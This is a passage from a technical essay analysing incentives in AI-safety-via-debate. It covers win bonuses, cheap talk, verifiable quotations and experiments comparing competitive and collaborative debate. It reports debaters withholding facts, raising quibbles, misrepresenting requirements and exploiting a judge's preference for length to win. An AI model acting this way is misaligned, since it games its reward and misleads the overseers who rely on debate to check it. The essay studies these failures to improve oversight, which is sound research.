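If A has contributed openly, B gets R for doing the same and S + λ for playing for position. B therefore contributes openly as long as λ is less than R − S, which is 0.8 in the example.

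Now consider A. While λ is below R − S, B will copy whatever A does, so A is really choosing between R for both of them and P + λ for both of them. A contributes openly only if R is the larger, which gives Young's threshold:

λ* = R − P

In the example, λ* is 0.3. If λ exceeds R − S, B plays for position whatever A does. A would then get only S by contributing openly, so A plays for position too.

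| λ | B's best reply to an open A | A's payoff if open | A's payoff if it plays for position | Quality of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Contribute openly (1 against 0.4) | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Contribute openly (1 against 0.7) | 1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | Play for position (1.1 against 1) | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

In the middle row, where λ = 0.5, only B is willing to cooperate. If A opened with the kidney tests and asked which drug would suit the patient, B would earn more by completing the joint plan than by arguing for its own. But A never opens that way, because it does better when both compete. An overseer who tested B by giving it such openings would see it cooperate every time, and might wrongly conclude that the bonus was harmless.

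If P is what the better debater could score alone, λ* equals Δ, the gain from pooling. A very small bonus is then enough to stop cooperation between debaters who have little to teach each other. If pooling would add 0.007, any bonus above 0.007 blocks the joint answer, but the overseer loses only that 0.007 gain.

Young proves only that a large enough bonus has this effect in some games. The proof assumes the order R > P > S, and Young doesn't estimate λ for any real training run.

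### Withholding over several rounds

Most debates have more than one round, and Young also considers how knowledge passes from B to A as a debate goes on. To simplify the model, suppose B has m separate facts that A lacks and can tell A one per round. An open B starts with the most useful fact, and A has everything relevant after at most m rounds. For instance, if A's best score alone is 0.7 and three equally useful facts would bring it to 1, its score rises to about 0.81 after one round, 0.91 after two and 1 after three.

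A debater playing to win might withhold useful facts. Young describes this with a revelation rate, γ (gamma), which compares the value of what B reveals in a round with the most valuable thing it could have revealed. A fact's value is its contribution to the square of the score. At γ = 1, B is fully open. At γ = 0, B reveals only things that don't matter, so A never learns anything useful. Young concludes that the exchange takes on the order of m/γ rounds, so a rate of one quarter could make it about four times as long as it would be if B were fully open.

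That overstates the power of withholding in this model. If B has to reveal a new fact in every round, it runs out after m rounds, whatever the order. For example, if B has eight facts and only three matter, it can stall for five rounds with the other five, but it must then reveal the useful ones in rounds six, seven and eight. To hold out longer, B would have to repeat itself or say nothing new, which a judge might well notice. The danger is that the debate ends too early. After four rounds with a stalling B, A's best score would still be 0.7.

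Young suggests that γ is close to 1 when λ is below λ* and falls to 0 when λ is above it, but doesn't prove this, taking γ as given and never solving the game with many rounds. Debaters who play for position may still reveal their facts, as they do in the patient example by attacking each other's plans. A bonus for winning can therefore stop debaters from combining their facts even when they hide none of them.

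### The overseer loses and the debaters gain

Young's analysis of the bonus stops at λ*. The calculations below use the same payoffs, or slightly modified versions of them, but are not in the paper.

At λ = 0.5, both debaters earn 1.2 when they play for position and 1 when they contribute openly, so A's choice makes B better off too. Even if they could sign a binding contract beforehand, they would agree to play for position. The overseer loses, because it gives out 2.4 in rewards instead of 2 and gets a plan worth 0.7 instead of 1. Young calls the result a coordination failure and writes that A "defects" because of a "temptation payoff", but these words come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which one player gains by exploiting the other, and A does not exploit B here.

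People often get round a failure to cooperate by making promises, dealing with each other repeatedly, or sharing the proceeds, but none of these would help with debaters who both prefer the outcome they already have. If each debater received the sum of their two payoffs, for example, each would get 2 when both contributed openly and 2.4 when both played for position. The overseer has to lower the bonus or pay it differently.

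The formula for λ* implies that the quality lost is always smaller than the bonus, because the loss is R − P and occurs only when λ is greater than R − P. An overseer can therefore limit the loss to 0.05 by paying a bonus of 0.05, without knowing R, P or S. But the bonus also has to be large enough to make finding flaws worthwhile.

This bound depends on Young's assumption that a mismatch is the worst outcome, which may not hold. In the patient example, a sensible judge could ignore A's half-finished plan and adopt B's complete one, which is worth 0.7. The judge might even lower B's dose a little because of A's warning about the kidneys, in which case one open contribution would be better than none.

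Suppose this raises S to 0.8, and λ is 0.25. If A contributes openly, B can now exploit it, getting 1.05 by playing for position and only 1 by contributing openly. A would be left with 0.8, so it plays for position as well, and both debaters get 0.95 instead of 1. This time the debaters do lose, because the 0.3 loss in quality is larger than the bonus. Cooperation now fails once λ exceeds R − S, or 0.2, which is lower than Young's threshold of 0.3. A judge who can make good use of a single open contribution limits the damage when only one debater is open, but also gives B more reason to play for position while A contributes openly.

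### A bonus that one debater takes from the other

Young's bonus is closer to a payment for arguing like an advocate than to a reward for winning. Both debaters collect it when both play for position, whereas a debate normally has one winner.

A relative bonus comes nearer to the usual arrangement. A debater gains λ for playing for position and loses λ if its opponent does so. With Young's original ordering of the quality scores, the payoffs become:

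| | B contributes openly | B plays for position |
|---|---|---|
| **A contributes openly** | R, R | S − λ, S + λ |
| **A plays for position** | S + λ, S − λ | P, P |

When both debaters compete, the gains and losses cancel and each gets P. A no longer gains from mutual competition, because R is greater than P however large λ is. A contributes openly as long as it can rely on B to do the same, which B will do while R is greater than S + λ. The threshold for λ therefore rises from R − P (0.3) to R − S (0.8). At λ = 0.5, a relative bonus produces the best plan, whereas Young's bonus produced a plan worth 0.7.

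When λ is above 0.8, the game is a true prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest: exploiting a cooperator, mutual cooperation, mutual defection and being exploited. At λ = 0.9, these are 1.1, 1, 0.7 and −0.7. Whatever the other does, each debater does better by playing for position, so both get 0.7 when they could have had 1 by cooperating.

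Taking turns does not help with this kind of dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with David Hume's story of two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. The second farmer won't help today, because the first would have no reason to return the favour tomorrow. Both work alone and lose their harvests. Sharing payoffs would help, because if each debater received the sum of the two payoffs, the bonuses would cancel and only quality would count. However, sharing payoffs did not counteract Young's bonus at λ = 0.5.

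### Do language models play these equilibria?

Training seems to push language models towards the selfish outcome in games like the prisoner's dilemma. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each player only for its own payoff. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than a purely greedy player would be, and all became greedier during training.

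Another of their games resembles debate more closely because each player has private information. Two players must divide some coins, and the players' hidden rock, paper or scissors hands determine who values the coins at 10 each and who values them at 1. The players exchange messages, then each proposes a split. They do best over many rounds if they reveal their hands and give the coins to whoever values them more. After training, the players revealed their hands honestly but, as with the two treatment plans, did not use the information to improve the joint result. Each proposed to take all the coins, and they earned an average of 27.5 per round.

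Players trained on the sum of both rewards earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum. But when Piche and colleagues paired them with the greedy players, they earned only 17.5, while the greedy players earned 50.6. A debater trained to maximise joint quality could be similarly vulnerable to one trained to win.

Models not trained on a particular game are much less predictable. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 standard games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% of moves for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People playing a single round cooperate about 37% of the time.

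Some of the games lasted ten rounds. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in the last round, when nobody can punish a defector, and therefore none in the ninth, and so on back to the start. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, so its play matched the prediction only in the last round. Affonso found that a model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability.

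If an experimenter only prompts two models to debate, their willingness to cooperate may depend more on how their developers trained them than on λ. Mentioning a bonus in the prompt doesn't change what the models were rewarded for in earlier training. Young's threshold is more plausible as a prediction about debaters trained for a long time on these particular payoffs.

### When neither debater can see the other's choice

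A protocol might have both debaters write an opening answer before seeing the other's, instead of taking turns. With Young's original bonus and simultaneous moves, both playing for position is always an equilibrium, even at λ = 0, because a debater who contributes openly while the other plays for position creates a mismatch and gets only S. Both contributing openly is also an equilibrium if λ is below R − S.

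When λ is below 0.3, the game is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but hunting it makes sense only for a hunter who trusts the other to do the same.

Young writes that the sequential structure of debate "becomes a liability" because it gives the first mover a reason to deviate, but this is true only when λ is between 0.3 and 0.8. In that range, mutual openness is an equilibrium if the debaters move at the same time, but not if A moves first. Even when it is an equilibrium, both debaters would prefer the other one. Below 0.3, taking turns secures cooperation, because A can show its contribution first and B no longer has to guess.

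When debaters move simultaneously and λ = 0.2, a debater should contribute openly only if it assigns at least a 54% probability to the other doing so. A debater with no information about the other's move might treat both moves as equally likely. Its average payoff is then (R + S)/2, or 0.6, for contributing openly and (S + P)/2 + λ, or 0.45 + λ, for playing for position. Contributing openly is the better choice only if λ is below (R − P)/2, or 0.15. Game theorists call the equilibrium that passes this test risk-dominant.

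A bonus between 0.15 and 0.3 is therefore safe only if the debaters take turns. The relative bonus gives the same limit of 0.15. It makes mutual competition less attractive, but it also increases a debater's loss from contributing openly when the other doesn't, and in this test the two effects cancel.

Risk matters in training because a model has to learn alongside a partner that is still making mistakes. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) notes that in a symmetric game, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin of attraction, which is the range of starting behaviours from which learning leads to that equilibrium.

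*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) reports a similar result from experiments with simple learners trained by policy-gradient methods, which are also used in much reinforcement learning for language models. The learners got 4 each for hunting the stag together and 1 each for both hunting hares. If only one hunted the stag, the one who hunted a hare got 3. They rarely learned to hunt the stag, and they did so even less often as the experimenters lowered the payoff for hunting it alone. Debaters who open simultaneously could likewise learn to play for position even when the bonus is well below Young's threshold.

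### Pure constant-sum rewards have no safe level

Every reward considered so far includes something for the quality of the joint output, but debaters who receive r and 1 − r get nothing for it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that any two-person game becomes zero-sum if each player cares only about its own payoff minus the other's. In Young's game, both debaters receive the same quality score, so the subtraction removes it. If only one debater plays for position, it gets λ and its opponent gets −λ. If they make the same move, both get zero.

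Playing for position is then a dominant strategy for any λ above zero, so there is no threshold below which an overseer could keep λ to prevent it. Young's λ* therefore doesn't apply to the standard debate reward, and would matter only if the overseer also rewarded quality.

We can work out how large that payment would have to be. Let the overseer give quality a weight of α and the win a weight of 1 − α. A debater that plays for position alone wins outright and gets r = 1, its opponent gets 0, and each gets ½ if they make the same move. This is equivalent to a relative bonus of

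λ = (1 − α)/(2α).

With the example's quality scores, debaters who take turns cooperate if λ is below 0.8, so quality must make up more than about 38% of the weight. If they move simultaneously, quality must make up more than about 77% for openness to be the less risky choice. Other values of R, P and S would change both percentages, but under these assumptions a small weight on quality is not enough.

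The Google DeepMind experiments show how training with a constant-sum reward can weaken the effect of a cooperative instruction. In one version, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so late in training, when he behaved just like a Bob prompted to make the strongest case against Alice.

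Bob earns nothing if he confirms a correct solution and all eight votes go to Alice, but he earns 0.125 if he quibbles about whether the problem meant real or complex numbers and wins a single vote. Kenton and colleagues saw Bob raise such quibbles, which occasionally earned him part of the reward but rarely a majority of it. Their result fits the prediction that playing for position dominates under a constant-sum reward. It can't show whether Young's threshold is right, because neither debater received a separate reward for quality.

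### What the judge counts as winning

In all these versions of the game, a debater earns the bonus by arguing for its own side. This is true even in Young's version, where the judge scores quality perfectly. A judge who can recognise a valuable contribution might instead award the win to the debater who made it.

Call the probability of this q. If one debater contributes openly and the other plays for position, the judge gives the win to the open one with probability q. Under the relative bonus, the debater playing for position gains λ with probability 1 − q and loses λ with probability q, so on average it gains

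λ(1 − q) − λq = λ(1 − 2q).

The open debater loses the same amount. The earlier results for the relative bonus still hold if we replace λ with λ(1 − 2q). At q = 0, the judge always rewards playing for position, so those results are unchanged. At q = 1/2, the bonus has no average effect on the choice, and above 1/2 it favors openness.

A bonus of λ = 0.9 was too large for cooperation when q was zero. If the debaters take turns, a q of about 0.06 is enough to bring the effective bonus below 0.8. If they move simultaneously, openness becomes the less risky choice when q is above about 0.42. Above about 0.78, openness is a dominant strategy, because even a debater that is alone in contributing openly can expect more than P.

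Under a pure constant-sum reward, playing for position is the dominant strategy when q is below one half. When q is above one half, contributing openly is dominant, even though the reward does not depend on quality. Raising λ then strengthens the incentive to cooperate. Young suggests that combining knowledge may require weaker competition than oversight does, but this follows only if the judge tends to reward the debater who holds back.

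The rules of a debate can set q in advance. Irving and colleagues' rule against switching answers in mid-debate lowers q towards zero because it penalises the contribution the overseer wants. A rule that let debaters revise their answers and credited useful revisions would raise q.

Even with good rules, a judge may give the win to whoever sounds more convincing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to judge debates about detective mysteries. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had regenerated only one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a known bias, using professional jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the judge.

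These changes raised the manipulated side's chance of winning by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They helped that side whether it was right or wrong. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less.

As a rough illustration, suppose an open contributor would win half the time against a plain-spoken opponent, and the opponent's rhetoric lowers that rate by the same 8.6 percentage points. Then q is 0.414, and a relative bonus of 0.9 has the same effect as a bonus of about 0.15. That is far too small to stop cooperation between debaters who take turns, and roughly at the limit for those who move simultaneously. But both debaters in the experiment were advocates, so it didn't measure how judges treat an open contributor.

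Debaters trained against a particular judge may also find much stronger techniques than these. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques grew much longer and that he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Against such an opponent, an open contributor would hardly ever win, and q would be close to zero even if the judge's instructions favored openness.

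## When competing debaters tell the judge nothing

In Young's game, the judge can see how good the output is, so the debaters don't have to convince it. A real judge hears about the patient's kidneys or the drug interaction from debaters who want to win, and has to decide whether to believe them. If it can't believe them, it may not use what they know, even when the bonus for winning is below λ*.

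### Cheap talk and babbling

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an informed adviser and a decision maker whose choice affects them both. Suppose the right budget for a repair is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the adviser wants 0.1 more than the right amount. If the decision maker accepted the adviser's figure, the adviser would overstate the right amount by 0.1, so the decision maker can't believe exact figures.

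If both dislike a miss in proportion to its square, the adviser can credibly report only whether the right budget is below or above 0.3. The decision maker then chooses the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. An adviser who knows the right budget is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those two choices, so it has no reason to misreport the range. The more the adviser wants to overspend, the less it can convey, and an adviser who wants 0.25 or more above the right amount can convey nothing.

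In a babbling equilibrium, the adviser's messages are unrelated to the truth and the decision maker ignores them. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the decision maker would ignore an informative message too, and listening to noise wouldn't help. Wolitzky explains in *Lecture 4* (2024) of an MIT game theory course that every cheap-talk game has one. If there are two possible decisions and the adviser always wants the same one, no equilibrium is informative.

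Suppose a judge must accept or reject 100 claims, 60 of which are true. With no other information, its best strategy is to accept them all, and it is wrong 40% of the time. Now suppose a supporting record exists for 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones.

| | True claims | False claims | Best verdict | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Record exists** | 48 | 8 | Accept | 8 |
| **No record** | 12 | 32 | Reject | 12 |

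A judge who knew which claims had a record would err only 20% of the time. But suppose the judge can learn about the records only from two debaters, A arguing for every claim and B against. If the judge trusted A, A would report a record for all 100 claims, and if it trusted B, B would deny that any existed. Their statements are the same whether or not there is a record, so the judge learns nothing from them and still errs 40% of the time.

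### Three rewards and three error rates

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, which they have since revised and retitled, apply this reasoning to debates about whether a model's response contains a mistake. Their judge starts with each debater's initial answer and reasoning, and updates correctly on whatever it hears. R₀ is its error rate without a debate. They compare three rewards for a debater:

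- in competitive debate, the probability that the judge adopts its answer
- in consensus-seeking debate, the probability that the two debaters agree
- in collaborative debate, the amount of information its message adds about the true answer

For competitive debate, Chen and colleagues conclude that the judge's error in the worst equilibrium is exactly R₀. The judge can always get R₀ by ignoring the debate, and can't count on anything better because the debaters may babble, sending messages unrelated to the truth. The proof mostly assumes this babbling rather than deriving it. It simply states that debaters who present whatever best serves their answers will babble.

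This result also implies that competition can't harm an ideal judge. But in Chen and colleagues' experiments, competitive debate often did worse than a single model. Babbling alone can't explain that, so the judges must have believed things they should have ignored. In the example, a judge whom B always persuades would reject every claim and be wrong 60% of the time.

For consensus-seeking debate, Chen and colleagues assume that only the points both debaters accept reach the judge. Leaving things out can't add information, so the judge does no better than it would with the full transcript, and may do worse. Suppose both debaters are honest, but A finds every record that exists and B finds only a quarter of them. The judge hears about a record for 12 of the true claims and 2 of the false ones. Of the other 86 claims, 48 are true, so the judge accepts all 86 as well and errs 40% of the time.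 With A's full report, it would have erred 20% of the time.

Rewarding agreement doesn't by itself produce this filter, though, because debaters who gain only by agreeing could pick an answer immediately without looking for records.

In collaborative debate, the judge errs at most R₀ of the time, and in the example an informative debater reduces the error to 20%. Chen and colleagues add that the error must fall whenever the messages contain any information about the truth, but this is too strong, because information reduces errors only when it can change a verdict. In the consensus example, news of a record raises the judge's confidence in a claim from 60% to 86%, and the absence of news lowers it only to 56%. The judge is better informed but still accepts every claim.

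### Does the ranking hold?

Chen and colleagues rank collaborative debate first, consensus-seeking debate second and competitive debate last, but they judge competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. In *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, Sanesi and Vaccari (2026) compare one biased news source with two rival ones. They warn that comparing a good equilibrium in one setting with a bad one in the other "can produce any welfare ranking".

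Suppose both debaters earn a reward whenever the judge's verdict is correct. Their incentives now match the judge's, but babbling is still an equilibrium, because a debater gains nothing by being informative if the judge ignores what it says. In the worst equilibrium under this shared reward, the judge's error rate is 40%, the same as under competition.

The reward that Chen and colleagues define avoids this problem by crediting debaters for information even if the judge ignores it. But an overseer can't calculate how much a debater's messages reveal about the true answers without knowing those answers, and an overseer who knew them wouldn't need the debate. The overseer could give the reward on practice questions with known answers and hope that the debaters stay informative on other questions. Chen and colleagues propose this kind of training, but so far they have only prompted models to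 collaborate. Rewarding debaters for how far they move the judge would be easy, but it would reward persuasion rather than information.

How well competition does in its best equilibrium depends on who knows what. If the debaters know the same facts, argue for fixed and opposite answers, and can say anything, then no equilibrium helps the judge. This is a stronger result than Chen and colleagues prove. Given how the judge responds to what it hears, let v be the highest chance of winning that debater A can guarantee itself. Because the reward is constant-sum, debater B can hold A to exactly v. Both debaters can say the same things whether the claim is true or false, so A wins with probability v either way, and the verdict is unrelated to the truth.

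Competing debaters can still inform the judge when each knows something the other doesn't. Suppose bolts and nuts come in two equally common sizes. Debater A has measured a bolt, debater B has measured a nut, and the judge must decide whether they fit. A wins if the judge says yes, and B wins if the judge says no. A doesn't know the size of the nut, so it can't tell whether lying about the bolt would help, and it may as well tell the truth. The same is true of B. If both report honestly at the same time, the judge gets the right answer even though each debater only wants to win.

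This equilibrium is fragile. If A spoke after B, it would know whether the parts fit and would lie when they didn't. If large nuts were more common, A would always report a large bolt. Wolitzky describes a more robust version, due to Battaglini, in which the question has several dimensions and each of two biased advisers reports only on the dimensions where its bias gives it no reason to mislead.

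Rivals can also be informative if they care about the decision as well as their own side. Suppose one adviser is slightly too eager to approve new drugs and another is slightly too cautious. The judge can believe the eager one when it recommends rejection, and the cautious one when it recommends approval. Sanesi and Vaccari show that in an equilibrium of this kind, adding an adviser with the opposite bias never makes the judge worse off. Debaters rewarded only for votes would never recommend against their own side, but they might if they were also rewarded for quality.

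### When the judge can check the evidence

The argument about v fails if the side that is right can show the judge something that the other side can't. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can show that 91 is 7 times 13 only because that is true. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) asked when competition between parties with verifiable information reveals everything relevant. In their model, which *Threshold Tests as Quality Signals* (2021) summarises, a party can make vague claims but not false ones. It names a set of possibilities that must include the true one.

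Suppose a used car has three faults out of a possible five. The seller may say "at most four" but not "at most two". A sceptical buyer who hears "at most four" assumes four, so the seller does better by admitting there are three, and the buyer doesn't need a second opinion. A naive buyer might guess two, the middle of the range, and the seller would have no reason to correct the guess.

A rival dealer who gains when the buyer thinks less of the car would then prove that it has three faults. If the buyer guessed too many faults, the seller would prove that it has only three. Either way, somebody gains by correcting the buyer's mistake, so the buyer doesn't have to be sceptical or know much about cars. Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can replace the decision maker's knowledge and scepticism when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

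*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) uses similar reasoning for senders who choose how much to reveal. Either sender can always reveal everything, so neither will accept less than it would get from full revelation, and in a zero-sum game neither can then get more. With cheap talk, by contrast, A can guarantee itself the same payoff whether its claim is true or false. A constant-sum reward can therefore make verifiable statements fully informative, even though it makes unverifiable ones worthless. Sanesi and Vaccari note that when opposed sources make fully verifiable reports, the receiver takes the right action in every equilibrium, so the choice of equilibrium doesn't matter here.

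These results require that each side can prove whatever helps its case, which often isn't so. In the example with 100 claims, A can produce a record if there is one, but B may be unable to prove that there is none. A judge who understands the game will reject a claim when A produces nothing, because the claim then has only a 27% chance of being true. A naive judge would keep the estimate at 60%, accept the claim, and err as often as before.

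Silence is also harder to interpret if a debater might not know the answer. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) studies senders who can conceal but not lie, and who sometimes have no information. An informed sender can then hide bad news by appearing uninformed. If A finds only half of the records that exist, a claim for which A produces no record has a 50% chance of being true, and the judge learns much less from A's silence.

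The debate may also end before the evidence runs out, as it did with Kovařík and Carey's list of features. In another of their models, each piece of evidence moves the judge by a fixed amount, and each debater reveals its strongest evidence first. The judge's final error then depends on how unevenly the unrevealed evidence favors the two sides. Kovařík and Carey point out that an overseer can put a limit on how far the remaining evidence could move the judge. If the losing debater has three turns left and its latest argument moved the judge by two points, it can gain at most six more points. Once the possible gain is too small to change the winner, the overseer can stop the debate.

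### What verified quotations change

Experimenters can make part of a debate checkable by giving the debaters a source text and having a program confirm that each quotation appears in it word for word. Chen and colleagues include such a check in their collaborative protocol. For the 100 claims, it would let the judge assume that no record exists unless a debater quotes from it. If A finds and quotes every record that exists, even a naive judge who makes this assumption errs only 20% of the time.

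The babbling argument also doesn't apply to competitive debate when quotations are checked, because the debaters can no longer say the same things whatever the truth is. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) held competitive debates about reading-comprehension questions. Model judges without access to the passage answered 75.6% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 92.5% for a judge with access. Judges were also more accurate after debate than after consultancy, which suggests that competition can lead to babbling but doesn't have to.

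The program checks only a quotation's wording, so a debater can still misrepresent its meaning. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the question was whether a maths problem written by a model met a list of requirements, and a debater misled the judge by insisting that "including the cost of the scooter is unnecessary". A debater can also mislead with an accurate quotation, for example by quoting a sentence that says a committee approved a plan in March and leaving out the next one, which says it withdrew its approval in May. An opponent who wants to win has a good reason to quote the second sentence.

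When no program can rule out a lie, an overseer can still discourage it with a penalty. In Sanesi and Vaccari's main model, sources can lie but lose more the further they depart from the truth. This prevents the simplest kind of babbling, because a source that the receiver ignores gains nothing by lying. It tells the truth to avoid the loss, so the receiver should listen to it. Penalizing misstatements that the opponent exposes might have a similar effect in debate.

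Predictable lies can be informative. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) describes equilibria in which the sources misreport but the decision maker can still infer the truth. For example, if a debater always overstates its confidence by ten points, a judge who knows this can subtract ten. Sanesi and Vaccari find that adding a rival source reliably helps the decision maker only if the rival faces a large enough penalty for lying. If the penalty is small, the rival may mislead the decision maker more than it restrains the original source.

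## Experiments comparing competitive and collaborative debate

In theory, competition can inform or mislead a judge, depending on what the debaters know and what the judge can check. Three studies have examined how language models behave in practice. Each gave the same models different instructions, so that they tried to win in one condition and worked without pressure to win in another.

### Finding mistakes in another model's answers

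In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, the revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues tested the three kinds of debate they had analysed in theory. The debaters had to decide whether GPT-4 had made a mistake when writing a maths problem to a list of requirements, checking a claim against evidence, or judging whether a factual question had an answer.

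In competitive debate, one model argued that the response contained a mistake, the other argued that it didn't, and each tried to persuade a judge. In consensus-seeking debate, the models read each other's answers and revised their own. Collaborative debate kept the judge and the opposite positions, but the debaters were prompted to seek the truth together. Each had to propose two to four tests that would settle the question, apply them to both sides, acknowledge the other debater's strongest point and name one way its own argument might fail.

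Chen and colleagues scored the verdicts with a measure called F2. It combines recall, the share of faulty responses that the judge flags, with precision, the share of flagged responses that really are faulty:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The researchers used F2, which gives more weight to recall than to precision, because they cared most about missed mistakes. The table shows average scores over ten runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge.

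| | GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1, GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | Llama 3.1, Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Collaborative** | 83.5 | 83.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 |
| **Consensus-seeking** | 82.1 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 77.2 |
| **Competitive** | 62.1 | 71.0 | 42.9 | 60.8 |
| **Better model alone** | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 |

Collaborative debate beat competitive debate by 12 to 37 points. It beat the better model alone by only 2 to 3 points for three of the four pairs of models, and did slightly worse for the fourth. Larger gains were possible, since a judge who always sided with whichever model was right would have made 18% to 77% fewer errors than the better model alone, depending on the models and the task.

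The choice of judge mattered much more when the debaters competed. With the same two debaters, competitive debate scored 62.1 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 71.0 with Llama 3.1, while the collaborative score hardly changed.

F2 is a poor measure of these verdicts, though. About 62% of the responses contained a mistake, so a judge that flagged every response would have perfect recall, 62% precision and an F2 of about 89, which is higher than any score in the table.

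We can see the problem more clearly in the maths task, which had 87 faulty responses and 53 sound ones. The published scores from a separate single run, with GPT-4o-mini judging itself and Llama 3.1, imply these counts:

| | Faulty responses caught | Sound responses flagged | Right verdicts out of 140 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini alone** | 85 | 44 | 94 | 89.1 |
| **Collaborative** | 87 | 48 | 92 | 90.1 |
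| **Consensus-seeking** | 86 | 48 | 91 | 89.2 |
| **Competitive** | 56 | 28 | 81 | 64.8 |
| **Flagging everything** | 87 | 53 | 87 | 89.1 |

After collaborative debate, the judge caught every faulty response, but it flagged 135 of all 140. Competitive debate still came last, though it trailed collaborative debate by 8 percentage points in accuracy, compared with 25 in F2. On the task about whether questions had answers, the same calculation gives 89 correct verdicts for collaborative debate, 82 for GPT-4o-mini alone and 73 for competitive debate. Competition therefore made the verdicts worse on both tasks, though by less in accuracy than in F2, and collaboration outperformed the single model on only one.

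In the transcripts, competing debaters misrepresented the requirements of the task and used overconfident phrases such as "fundamentally flawed" to sway the judge, which may explain why competition did harm. Debaters seeking consensus tended to repeat each other's arguments almost word for word instead of checking the response themselves. An independent rater examined the claims in debates where the two models had disagreed at the start. The evidence supported the largest share of claims in collaborative debates and contradicted the largest share in competitive ones.

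The collaborative protocol had an advantage when the two models agreed at the start, because it accepted their answer without a debate. The competitive protocol always held a debate, so a model sometimes had to attack an answer that both models believed. Chen and colleagues therefore tried competitive debate only on cases where the models disagreed. Its scores rose but stayed below those of collaborative debate for every pair of models, even when the collaborative scores included the cases where the models agreed.

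The collaborative prompt also asked for verified quotations, stated confidence and self-criticism. Removing all three lowered its average F2 score only from 86.2 to 85.6, so these features explain little of the gap. The instruction to collaborate seems to have mattered more.

That instruction didn't help when the debaters were copies of the same model. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 when they collaborated and 61.2 when they competed, while one copy working alone scored 82.2. The instruction also didn't help on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models could already mostly solve. Collaborating models got roughly 90% right, about as many as the better model did alone. Competing models got 88.4% right with a budget of four model calls per problem and 47.4% with eight.

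### Letting debaters change their answers

Chen and colleagues' collaborative debaters could accept each other's points, but each still had to defend a side. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They borrowed the idea from human mediation, where a mediator helps two parties find the crux of their dispute, the particular premise or step it depends on.

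In one example, the models had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and pick the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6 and defended it with 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out a 7. The crux is whether GPT-4o's calculation uses all four numbers, which a weak judge can check without solving the puzzle.

In disagreement resolution, each debater reads the other's latest answer and reasoning, lists every point where they disagree, and says who has the stronger argument on each. It then either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange ends when the two agree or after five turns, and a judge then reviews their final answers and reasoning. In the competitive version, the debaters defend their original answers for five rounds, and the judge reads the whole exchange.

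Jiang and colleagues tested the two protocols on 620 very difficult multiple-choice questions. They chose questions on which two strong models had independently given different answers, exactly one of which was right. The model pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What decided the answer | Average accuracy |
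|---|---|
| Judge without help | 19.6% |
| Judge after competitive debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser alone | 64.6% |

One of the two proposed answers was always right, so picking one at random would have given 50% accuracy. Competitive debate helped the judge only by narrowing the options to two. The judge did better after reading two separate cases than after a debate, so the exchange of arguments seems to have made the choice harder.

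Disagreement resolution beat competitive debate in 10 of 12 combinations of debaters, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Most of the advantage came from one pair of debaters. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 67.6% for GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but only from 52.2% to 56.5% for GPT-4o and Claude.

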